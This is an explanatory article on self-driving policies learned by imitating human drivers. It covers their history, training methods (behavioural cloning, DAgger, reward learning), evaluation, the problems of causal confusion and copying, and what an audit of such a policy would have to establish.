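# Interpreting and auditing self-driving policies learned from human driving

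## What is an imitation-learned driving policy, and what would an audit of it have to show?

A driving policy is the function inside a self-driving system that turns what the car senses into a planned path, or directly into commands for the steering and brakes. Engineers can write this function by hand as rules, or they can use imitation learning. In imitation learning, they record people driving and adjust a neural network (a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) until its output matches what the drivers did. A network trained this way steered a van in 1990. Later systems based on this approach now carry paying passengers and are being prepared for ordinary production cars.

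With this method, engineers do not have to spell out how to drive, so there are no written rules to look up. To find out whether the car stops for red lights, or only for other cars that have stopped at them, someone has to examine the trained network or watch what it does. An audit is an examination meant to establish how a policy will behave, and why, beyond the cases already observed. Audits would be useful to an authority deciding whether a system may go on sale, because the system has no long record on public roads at that point.

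### Modular and end-to-end designs

A human driver brakes while travelling at 12 metres per second towards a red light 45 metres ahead, behind a car that is already slowing.

A modular system splits this job into stages. Perception turns the camera and other sensor data into a list of objects, such as a red light at 45 metres and a car 20 metres ahead doing 8 metres per second. Prediction estimates where that car will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a trajectory (a sequence of future positions for the system's own car), and control converts it into brake pressure and steering angle. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes the usual planner in such systems as an elaborate set of rules, which often cannot cope with the number of situations on the road. But engineers can read what passes between the stages.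 If the car runs the light, they can check the log to see whether perception missed the light or the planner mishandled it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) counts this traceability as the main advantage of the design. The drawback is that an error in one stage flows into the next and grows.

An end-to-end model replaces the stages with one trained network, or a jointly trained set of them, running from sensors to planned path. Chen and colleagues define such models as "fully differentiable programs" that take in raw sensor data and produce a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any weight, including those that process the raw pixels, would alter the final error, and then adjust all the weights together. Between input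 and output there are only the network's activations, which are long lists of numbers that no engineer assigned to the traffic light or the car in front.

Many systems fall between these two. Chen and colleagues point out that an end-to-end model can still have perception and prediction parts with readable outputs, as long as all its parts are trained together. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, goes further. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he argues that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, not an architecture.

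An auditor of a hybrid system needs to know what its parts pass to each other. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components of its model pass each other learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training, and also produce a compact description of objects and road layout. A person can read the description but not the embeddings. In a design of this type, the description might correctly include a red light while the trajectory depends on something else in the embeddings. The description is therefore good evidence of what the network has registered, but weaker evidence of what made the car brake.

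### From ALVINN to cars on sale

Imitation-learned driving policies trace back to *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Pomerleau described at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. The network had 1,217 input units, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, 45 of which each represented a different sharpness of turn. This first version learned from artificial road images rather than human driving, because collecting enough photographs of real roads was impractical. Pomerleau wrote a program to draw the images and trained the network on 1,200 of them, each labelled with the correct turn. The network then drove a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Training took half an hour, whereas colleagues had needed many months of hand-tuning to reach a similar level with conventional image processing. Pomerleau attributed this advantage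 to the fact that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features", which also makes such a network hard to audit, because nobody specified which features it should use.

Learning by imitation came a year later, when Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that ALVINN could learn a new kind of road in under five minutes by watching a human drive it, and could drive at up to 20 miles per hour. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a radio-controlled car called DAVE also learned from camera images paired with a person's steering commands in the 2000s. It crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

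The chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 250,000 parameters on some 72 hours of human driving. The network took a single image from a front camera and output the inverse of the turning radius. Excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey. It also covered ten miles of a divided highway without intervention.

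Bojarski and colleagues designed the early layers to extract features from the image and the last layers to act as a controller, but they note that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. They deliberately left out human-readable intermediate steps such as lane detection. They argue that people choose such steps partly because they are easy to interpret, and that being easy to interpret does not guarantee good driving. They close by calling for methods to verify the network's robustness and better ways to visualise its internal processing.

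Of today's companies, Tesla describes such a policy most plainly. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, describes a single large network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next action, with no explicit perception step in between. He concedes that Tesla's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. The company gave it up because preferences such as how early to brake for an obstacle are hard to write as code. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he says the network learns such preferences from human driving data. He also says the model can output traffic lights, road boundaries or a plain-language explanation on request. The talk gives no figure for how often those outputs agree with what the car does. Elluswamy also presents trial-and-error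 training in a simulator as a use for Tesla's tools, but he doesn't say how much of the released policy comes from it.

The London company Wayve likewise describes its technology as end-to-end AI, built around a single model for the whole driving task. Understanding AI noted that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" but found no details of what it does. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) includes Waabi, another developer, among the companies taking the end-to-end approach.

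Waymo presents itself as an opponent of pure end-to-end systems. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in such systems and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the main model proposes. Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour Waymo, which has the longest head start. The model that proposes the trajectories is itself trained end to end, so Understanding AI suspects the real differences are smaller than either side admits. Waymo writes that it once relied heavily on manual driving data, that its driverless mileage now far exceeds that data, and that it also trains by reward and penalty in simulation. It does not give proportions, so it is hard to tell how far the model still imitates people.

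So "imitation-learned" is a matter of degree for the systems now on the road, and outsiders can only guess at the degree. Chen and colleagues remarked that there is little public information about how companies engineer and test these systems. The statements above give more detail than that remark suggests, but they are the makers' own descriptions.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

If the recorded driver in the red-light example brakes at a steady 2 metres per second squared, the car has covered 11, 20 and 27 metres after one, two and three seconds. It stops after 36 metres, a few metres behind the car in front. Given the same images, a policy proposes 11, 21 and 29 metres for the first three seconds. Its errors are 0, 1 and 2 metres, an average of 1 metre.

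Open-loop evaluation makes this comparison over thousands of recorded moments. The policy does not control the car, so the next image always comes from the human's drive, whatever the policy proposes. The method costs little to run, uses real sensor data and needs no simulator. Chen and colleagues distrust it because it penalises reasonable choices that the recorded driver did not make, such as merging into a turning lane a little later, and, more seriously, because it never puts the policy in the positions that its own driving would lead to.

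In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions change what it senses next. Three seconds into the example, the policy's car is 2 metres nearer to the car ahead than the human was, and moving faster. It now has to plan from a position that the recording does not contain. The average error of 1 metre does not show whether it will brake harder and stop in time. Elluswamy says that Tesla has likewise found that open-loop results can look amazing and still not carry over to how the car drives, though he declined to go into the reasons.

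Simulators differ in how fully they close the loop. Bojarski and colleagues built one that shifted each frame of recorded video to show roughly what the camera would have seen had the network been steering. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention, put the car back and deducted six seconds from the time counted as autonomous, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave 90% autonomy. Other traffic in the video moved as recorded, whatever the network did. Waymo calls replays in which traffic ignores the car "open-loop simulation" and considers them insufficient. In the red-light scene, if the policy braked earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind would drive straight through the policy's car.

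### What an audit would have to establish

An audit would first have to show which cues a decision depends on. In the red-light scene, a policy could brake because of the light, the slowing car ahead or the stop line. It could also rely on the car's ego status, meaning its own speed, acceleration and recent motion, which many policies receive as an input alongside the images. If the recorded driver has already touched the brake, a policy could predict more braking from ego status alone. All these cues occur together in the recording, so a policy that relied on any one of them would earn about the same open-loop score. They would not all occur together if the road ahead were empty or the car in front ran the light. Real systems have far more inputs. Elluswamy puts Tesla's at roughly two billion tokens (small units of input data) for 30 seconds of context, which the network has to reduce to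 a steering and an acceleration command.

An audit would also have to give grounds for expecting acceptable behaviour in situations nobody tested. A network returns an output for any input. When Bojarski and colleagues gave theirs a picture of a forest with no road, the activations in the first two layers were mostly noise, but a network that outputs only a steering value cannot signal that the road is missing. The direction ALVINN favoured at forks often swung back and forth between the two branches. Testers can add forests and forks to their tests once they have thought of them. Knowing which cues the policy uses would help with cases they have not thought of. If it demonstrably brakes for the traffic light itself, an auditor has some reason to expect it to stop for a red light at an empty junction that appears in no test.

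Companies retrain their models, and findings about one version may not hold for the next. Atakishiyev and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Salay and others, warn that separate training runs on the same data may yield different results. Elluswamy describes a partial remedy: replaying an old failure in simulation with the newest network driving. In his example, the original car passed rather close to a pedestrian, and the newer version moves aside much earlier. Such a replay can show that a known fault is gone, but it can't reveal a new fault in a scene that nobody saved.

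An auditor's access determines how much of this is possible. Black-box access lets the auditor feed the policy inputs and record its outputs, and white-box access adds the weights and activations. Pomerleau used both on ALVINN. With white-box access, he plotted the weights of individual hidden units and found that a network trained on roads of one width had developed filters for whole roads, while one trained on varied widths had units that responded to a single road edge. In a test that needed only black-box access, he replaced the laser range finder's signal with a constant, obstacle-free reading and saw no noticeable loss in driving performance, so the network could do without the sensor on that road. An auditor who has only driving logs could not run this test, because it requires choosing the inputs.

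ALVINN had 29 hidden units, few enough to look at one by one. A modern network is hard to understand even for someone who has its weights. Motional, a robotaxi developer with full access to its own models, says that neural networks "are not readily available for introspection".

What an audit has to prove also depends on who is responsible for the driving. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A person must supervise a Level 2 driver-assistance system throughout, while a Level 4 system drives without supervision within set conditions. The same company often develops both kinds of system. Wayve's rides with Uber in London, which began in September 2026, still have drivers on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Its production agreement with Mercedes-Benz is for driver assistance on city streets and highways,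 with the first customer cars expected within two years (Business Quarter, 2026, *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal*). Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Dutch approval for its supervised system and the launch of unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston, both in April.

When a person supervises the car, its safety record reflects both the policy and the person. Waymo argues that only driving without a human brings out situations that supervision "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning holds for the red light. If the supervisor brakes first, the car stops safely, but we can't tell from the log whether the policy would have stopped it.

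## How does a policy acquire its behaviour from human drivers?

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, and most other methods start from it. Engineers cut recorded drives into pairs. Each pair holds an observation s (camera images, the car's speed, the route) and the action a that the human took, or the path the human followed over the next few seconds. Training then adjusts the weights θ of the policy π to make the average loss over all N pairs as small as possible:

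L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the human's. In the red-light example, the policy's path was 0, 1 and 2 metres from the human's after one, two and three seconds. With a squared loss, that pair contributes (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.7.

A policy gets a low loss by staying close to the human, on average, in places where humans drove. The loss doesn't account for consequences. A path that ends a metre short of the human's gets the same loss as one that ends a metre beyond it, even if the longer path hits the car in front. A situation that makes up one training pair in 100,000 barely affects the average, so a network can handle it badly with almost no increase in loss. As in open-loop evaluation, other feasible paths count as errors, a problem that Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to fix in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*. If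 half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the output with the lowest squared loss is the average of the two, which runs straight into the obstacle. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that, for robots that handle objects, this kind of training similarly rewards the broad pattern of a movement across many scenes rather than precision in any one of them.

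### Why small errors grow

The loss covers only situations that human drivers encountered, and a small steering error can put the car in a situation that isn't in the recordings. A difference between the situations in training and those the policy encounters is called a distribution shift.

Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε = 0.001 in situations from the human's drives, and makes T = 100 decisions over ten seconds of driving. If it recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of errors is Tε = 0.1. If instead its first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it errs at every later step, the chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing this over the 100 steps gives about 4.9 expected errors. Over twenty seconds, the expected errors are 0.2 with recovery and 18.8 without it. Both policies have the same error rate on human data,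 so an open-loop test could not distinguish them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the expert's own situations, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In the example that is 10. The limit is tight in that the extra penalty does grow with the square of T on some problems, but it is a worst case. A car ten centimetres off the lane centre is in a situation much like many recorded ones, and will often return to the centre.

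The same paper introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the missing situations. Engineers train a policy on the expert's drives and let it drive. The expert then labels every situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labelled situations to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. The extra cost then falls to about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

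This improvement depends on u being small. On a wide, empty road, an expert can correct almost any single mistake, so u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. Beside a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, so u is close to T and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning. DAgger also needs an expert who can label any situation the policy reaches, and the number of training rounds it needs grows roughly with uT. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss does not have this shape.

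Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. With plain cloning, extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do when right next to an obstacle.

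*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap in performance between a cloned policy and the expert can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than quadratically. The result holds when the network uses the same weights at every step and can represent the expert's policy, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as the task got longer.

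Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results require a kind of accuracy that cannot be achieved when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are. They construct problems in which the error grows exponentially with T, even though the system damps disturbances on its own and both expert and imitator are smooth and deterministic. Cloning avoids this exponential growth if the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path. Policies that commit to several actions at a time also did better in their simulations. None of these theorems gives a failure rate for a particular car, but they are a reason to ask a manufacturer how many recoveries from mistakes its training data contain.

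### Synthetic mistakes and extra losses

Recordings of human driving contain few examples of a driver correcting a drift towards the kerb, so Waymo's research team made such examples artificially. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the scene, with the map, the traffic lights, the route and other road users drawn as boxes, and produced a trajectory. Pure imitation was not enough, even though the network did not have to do the perception itself. The car got stuck behind vehicles parked on narrow streets, or hit them.

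To create a mistake, the team took a recorded trajectory and shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and its heading by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the shifted point back to the original end. Some of these paths ran into other cars or off the road. The team included them deliberately because the recordings contained no collisions. New loss terms penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or off-road ground. The team also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to give the new penalties more influence.

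They added these ingredients one at a time and tested each version in simulation. In 20 scenarios with a parked car, every version before the final one hit the car about half the time, even those with the synthetic mistakes and the new penalties. The final version, trained with the imitation loss switched off half the time, collided in 10% of the scenarios. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a curve, the purely imitative version never recovered and the final one always did. The final version did worse behind a slow car, where it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. In open-loop evaluation, the purely imitative version matched the recorded paths more closely than the final version, even though the final version drove far better.

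More recently, *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model used in production, in a simulator built from recordings of real streets. A program with access to the map served as the expert, computing a path back to the route from wherever the policy had ended up. After further training on human recordings alone, the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route corridor in 91 of 433 scenes. With training on the policy's own situations, the number fell to 35. The team also used these scenes to choose its final design, so these figures may somewhat overstate the gain.

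Failures to stay on the road or route fell from 56 to 16, while front collisions stayed at 15. The policy improved only at what the training losses covered. The training targets corrected the car's path but never included slowing down, and the team had designed the obstacle penalty so that it could bend a path but not shorten it.

### Ranking candidate paths

A trajectory-scoring planner picks the best path from a list of candidates. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 700,000 paths from a driving dataset and grouped them into as many as 8,192 typical ones, each four seconds long. For every training scene, a program simulated each typical path and used rules to check whether the car would avoid causing a collision, stay on drivable ground, keep enough time to any potential collision, ride comfortably and make progress.

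The network learns to predict all of these results from camera and lidar data, along with an imitation score that is higher the closer a path lies to the human's. On the road it has no access to the simulation, so it ranks the candidates by a weighted combination of its own predictions. The team searched for the weights that worked best and settled on 0.01 to 0.1 for the imitation score, 0.1 to 1 for the collision and drivable-area scores, and 1 to 10 for the remaining group. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a planned path for four seconds among traffic that moves as recorded, a comparable planner with only the imitation score reached 80.9 out of 100, and the full version reached 86.5. NAVSIM grades paths by the same rules that supplied the training scores, so part of the gain comes from training towards the test.

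A planner of this type can only choose from the paths on its list. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore added 100 paths that a second network generates for each scene. On a harder version of the benchmark, picking one of the generated paths at random scored 25.6, and letting the scorer pick scored 36.7. Another scorer trained on 16,384 fixed paths, with a random half left out each time, and then chose from a combined list. It scored 43.4. Rao and colleagues apply the rules to the training targets as well. They deformed the human's path in each scene, simulated the results, and kept 2.61 million good alternatives across about 96,000 scenes for the network to learn from. A program therefore supplies most of that system's examples of good driving, though each one starts from a human path.

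An auditor can examine a scoring planner's predictions. If the car brakes, the log can show that the planner rejected the faster path because of a high predicted collision risk, but not what in the image led to that prediction. The predictions can also fail in new surroundings. Gao and colleagues ran DrivoR, a scoring planner with 93.7 points on NAVSIM, on their own set of 433 closed-loop scenes without retraining it, and it failed in 217.

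### Rewards learned from drivers, and rewards written by engineers

Engineers wrote the rules in Hydra-MDP, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover them from human driving. In the classic form described by Chen and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the stop line, harshness of braking and progress, and the algorithm looks for weights that give the expert's behaviour a high reward. Recent driving systems more often learn a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Training pushes the cost of the human's path below that of other sampled paths by some margin, and the car then follows the lowest-cost path it can find. Other versions train a second network to distinguish human drives from the policy's, and reward the policy for drives that this network mistakes for human ones.

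Chen and colleagues think that learned costs make decisions easier to interpret, and a map of the parts of the road to which a planner assigns high cost is more readable than raw activations. But ambiguity in the recordings carries over to the rewards that inverse reinforcement learning infers from them. In the red-light example, a reward for obeying the light and a reward for keeping clear of the car ahead would explain the braking equally well.

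Reinforcement learning works in the other direction: the policy drives in simulation, collects a reward that engineers have defined, and adjusts its weights to collect more. The best evidence that this helps in rare situations comes from Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco with both objectives at once:

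expected total reward + λ · (average log-probability of the human's actions)

The number λ sets the weight given to imitation. Where human examples are plentiful, imitation and the reward both guide the policy, and in unfamiliar situations the reward dominates. The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the road edge, and it becomes negative as the car gets closer.

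To find the hard cases, the team used a classifier that predicts whether a ten-second segment would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it. On the most difficult segments, the policy trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning collided or left the road over 38% less often than the one trained by imitation alone. The advantage was smaller in ordinary traffic, where imitation already did well. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly. The other vehicles in these tests only replayed their recorded movements, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in traffic that reacts to it.

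Engineers now more often use the reward to fine-tune a policy that has already learned to imitate human drivers. On a simulated benchmark with long routes, every earlier method that *CLEAR* (2026) compares failed every route, even after large-scale imitation, and reinforcement fine-tuning improved every measure. The benchmark is hard partly because the routes are long, so this is weaker evidence about rare events. *OPTED* (2026) explains that the method takes a lot of computation because it needs a great many attempts, and for a camera-based policy the simulator has to render new images at every step of each attempt.

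Moments when a safety driver takes over are another source of hard cases. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compares several ways of using these takeovers in five difficult types of scenario. Imitating them raised the success rate to 75.3%, and a method designed for imperfect takeovers did best in four of the five types. In one test, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original model braked at 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time. Optimising fixed, hand-written objectives worked slightly better than the other methods when the car met oncoming traffic, which moves fairly predictably, but helped little in the other scenarios.

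### What the training data and losses can show an auditor

The training data and loss functions are the closest thing a learned policy has to a specification. An auditor can examine both without inspecting the network's internals, if the manufacturer provides them.

The easiest limits to find in a policy are those caused by gaps in its training data. Bansal and colleagues removed all highway driving from their data because the network's input covered only 64 metres ahead. They also report that the network could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, for which they had too few examples. Anyone with a list of what the data contained could have predicted both limits before any test drive.

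It is useful to count how often rare events appear in the training data. *M4World* (2026), a project that generates artificial driving video, reports that many unusual objects appeared in fewer than five of its clips. A count that low would be a reason to test the object separately, but it does not prove that the policy will fail, since a network may respond to a strange obstacle much as it does to a familiar one. Training on more of the hard cases is not enough either. When Lu and colleagues trained the imitation-only policy on just the hardest 1% of their data, it did significantly worse than when trained on all of it, while the policy with a reward still performed well.

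The recordings also contain the drivers' habits, good and bad. An auditor could measure how often the recorded drivers exceeded the speed limit or rolled through stop signs, and expect a cloned policy to do so at a similar rate unless another loss discourages it. Sometimes engineers keep a habit on purpose. The targets in *Lao Siji* preserve the human's position in the lane, which occasionally crosses a lane line, and Gao and colleagues left out the lane penalty for those examples because they thought it would make the policy too rigid. The auditor would have to look at the scenes to find out whether a driver crossed the line carelessly or, for example, to give a cyclist more room. Benchmarks can hide such habits. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the second version of NAVSIM gives a policy a full score on any rule that the recorded human also broke in that scene.

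Losses and rewards deserve the same scrutiny, especially for what they omit. The reward that Lu and colleagues used covers collisions and the road edge but has no term for traffic lights. Running a red light at an empty junction would not reduce that policy's reward, so it can learn to stop there only from the imitation term. The number of such stops in the training data is therefore important to an auditor.

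Even a large number of training examples of drivers stopping at stop signs would not show that the network learned to stop because of the signs. It may have learned to stop from some other cue, such as its own past motion. Bansal and colleagues expected that a network relying on past motion would never stop for a stop sign when it drove by itself, so they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. When they later removed the stop signs from 20 simulated scenes, the car responded correctly each time. This test provided evidence about what the network responds to that inspecting the training data could not.

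## Why can a policy score well for the wrong reasons?

Bansal and colleagues were guarding against causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the human's action in the data but did not cause it. Such a cue can predict the recorded action as well as the true cause or better, so this reliance cannot be detected from recordings alone. It causes problems once the policy drives, because the policy's own actions then change the cue.

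### When more information makes driving worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both reach a low training loss, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives, no human presses the brake pedal, so the light stays off and the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network never saw the light, so it had to learn to brake in response to pedestrians.

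In the recordings, p(brake | light on) is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual, so p(brake | do(light on)) is just the driver's usual probability of braking. Behavioural cloning estimates the first probability, but a policy that controls the car needs the second. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recasts the example with the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

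De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control problems and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn in a corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. Those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never performed as well. In Pong, the policy given the digit predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the policy without it, but played worse.

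The team planted these cues, so the experiments don't show how often such cues occur naturally. For driving, the paper cites earlier results by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out data than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989). Yet it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though collision counts varied a lot between runs.

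The proposed remedy is to find the real causes by experiment. It assumes that the observation consists of n separate factors, each of which either causes the expert's action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or more than a billion for 30 factors. The team trained one network with random subsets of the factors hidden, so that it could serve as the policy for any combination. They then ran it with different subsets and recorded the total reward, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the policy's action depended most on the subset. A simple linear model estimated how much each factor helped, so they didn't have to try every combination.

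On the two control problems, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. In two of the three Atari games, the method matched a policy that never saw the digit. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games. The method depends on having separate factors, and performance dropped when the team scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each number mixed several factors. The team had tested the method only in simplified settings. In driving, a camera image doesn't arrive in separate factors, and trying out subsets of factors means letting a policy drive while it ignores, say, pedestrians.

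Later driving research has mostly used narrower fixes, such as hiding inputs, adding rewards or, in *GABRIL* (2025), using records of where people look. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) still calls causal confusion a persistent challenge. In 2026, Guo and colleagues wrote that every known form of causal confusion had needed its own fix and that no fix had been shown to work on another form. They also mention researchers who blame distribution shift instead. An auditor doesn't need to settle this, because under either explanation a policy can do well on recordings and badly on the road.

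### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A car waiting at a red light is almost always still stopped a tenth of a second later. A policy that receives the car's speed as input can therefore learn that a stopped car should not accelerate. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator to imitate a program that knew the position of everything in the simulated town. Some of these policies stopped the car and never applied the throttle again.

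More data could make this worse. On empty roads in an unfamiliar town and weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips, while one trained on 100 hours completed 55%. Trips that ran out of time, including those where the car had stopped for good, rose from 4% to 42%. The researchers suggest that most extra hours repeat the same few behaviours, so the amount of data grows faster than its variety. But in the training town, timeouts stayed at or below 3% even with 100 hours, and in the new town with familiar weather, they fell slightly on empty roads.

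The same policies also ran red lights. The 100-hour policy crossed 27% of them in familiar conditions and 78% in the new town and weather. A simple count of a policy's stops would therefore be misleading, because a policy can stand still far too often and yet ignore most red lights.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or a traffic light, and depend less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

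Tests have since become better at catching the severe form, in which a policy has only learned to stay stopped. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) notes that Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, starts every scenario with the car at a standstill. Such a policy therefore fails immediately, but the benchmark might not catch one that hesitates too long after some stops.

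### Copying the previous action

Even without a speed reading, a policy that receives several recent frames can infer the driver's previous action. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 10 seconds, with ten decisions per second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver on 399 of the 400 decisions. Its only error comes when the light turns green, so if it controlled the car, it would never leave the light.

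In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. Ordinary driving nearly always meets the first condition, and a policy that receives video or ego status meets the second.

Researchers checked whether cloned policies were copying their own previous actions in six simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's. The cloned policy was more predictable in all six. On a hopping task, the error in predicting its actions was about an eighth of the error for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some cloned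 robots never started moving at all. This check needs only logs of the policy in control, so an auditor could run it on a car. High predictability would be a warning sign rather than proof of copying, since a cautious, smooth driver is predictable too.

The policy should keep some information about the previous action, because the current action usually resembles it. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary and the current action, while training the policy to prevent this. The policy had to discard all information about the previous action except what it had in common with the current one. Performance improved significantly across the tasks, though none of them involved a car.

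Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a driving test for the problem in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They added new destinations to 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data. The new destinations were as far away as the original ones but reached by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This produced about 9,100 cases in which one second of past motion could lead to several destinations. A planner that only extends its past motion will miss most of them.

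A planner trained only by imitation reached 51% of the original destinations and 21% of those in the larger set. This drop overstates the copying, because the planner was not given the destination and followed its most probable path. When the team let it follow whichever of its six candidate paths ended nearest the destination, it reached 31%. No human drove to the new destinations, so nobody knows how many a good driver would have reached.

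Adding reinforcement learning raised the figure to 50%, although this version did receive the destination. Collisions rose from 16% to 22%, and runs that left the road rose from 9% to 27%. The new policy got stuck much less often, but many of the runs that no longer got stuck ended in an accident.

### Can copying be the exact solution?

Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that copying, one form of causal confusion, can be the exact solution to the imitation problem, in which case no amount of data would remove it. They study a robot with a frozen base policy and a small added network that learns corrections from a human operator's takeovers.

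Suppose the base policy wants to turn a joint by 5 degrees and the operator turns it by 2. The added network should then output −3, the operator's action minus the base policy's. If the network receives the 5 as an input, it can copy that number with its sign flipped and cancel the base policy's action completely. It then has to work out the 2 by itself from the camera images. In symbols, with a_b for the base action, a_h for the operator's action and Δ for the correction, the training error is

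Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy whose output is a_b + Δ, so the two training problems have the same best solutions. The small network ends up learning the whole task from a few takeovers, in situations where the much larger base policy had already failed.

The algebra is right, but cancelling the base policy is not necessarily harmful. A perfect solution to the cloning problem would still reproduce the operator's action every time. The harm comes from a small network and scarce data. More takeovers could reduce the harm, but they would not stop the cancellation.

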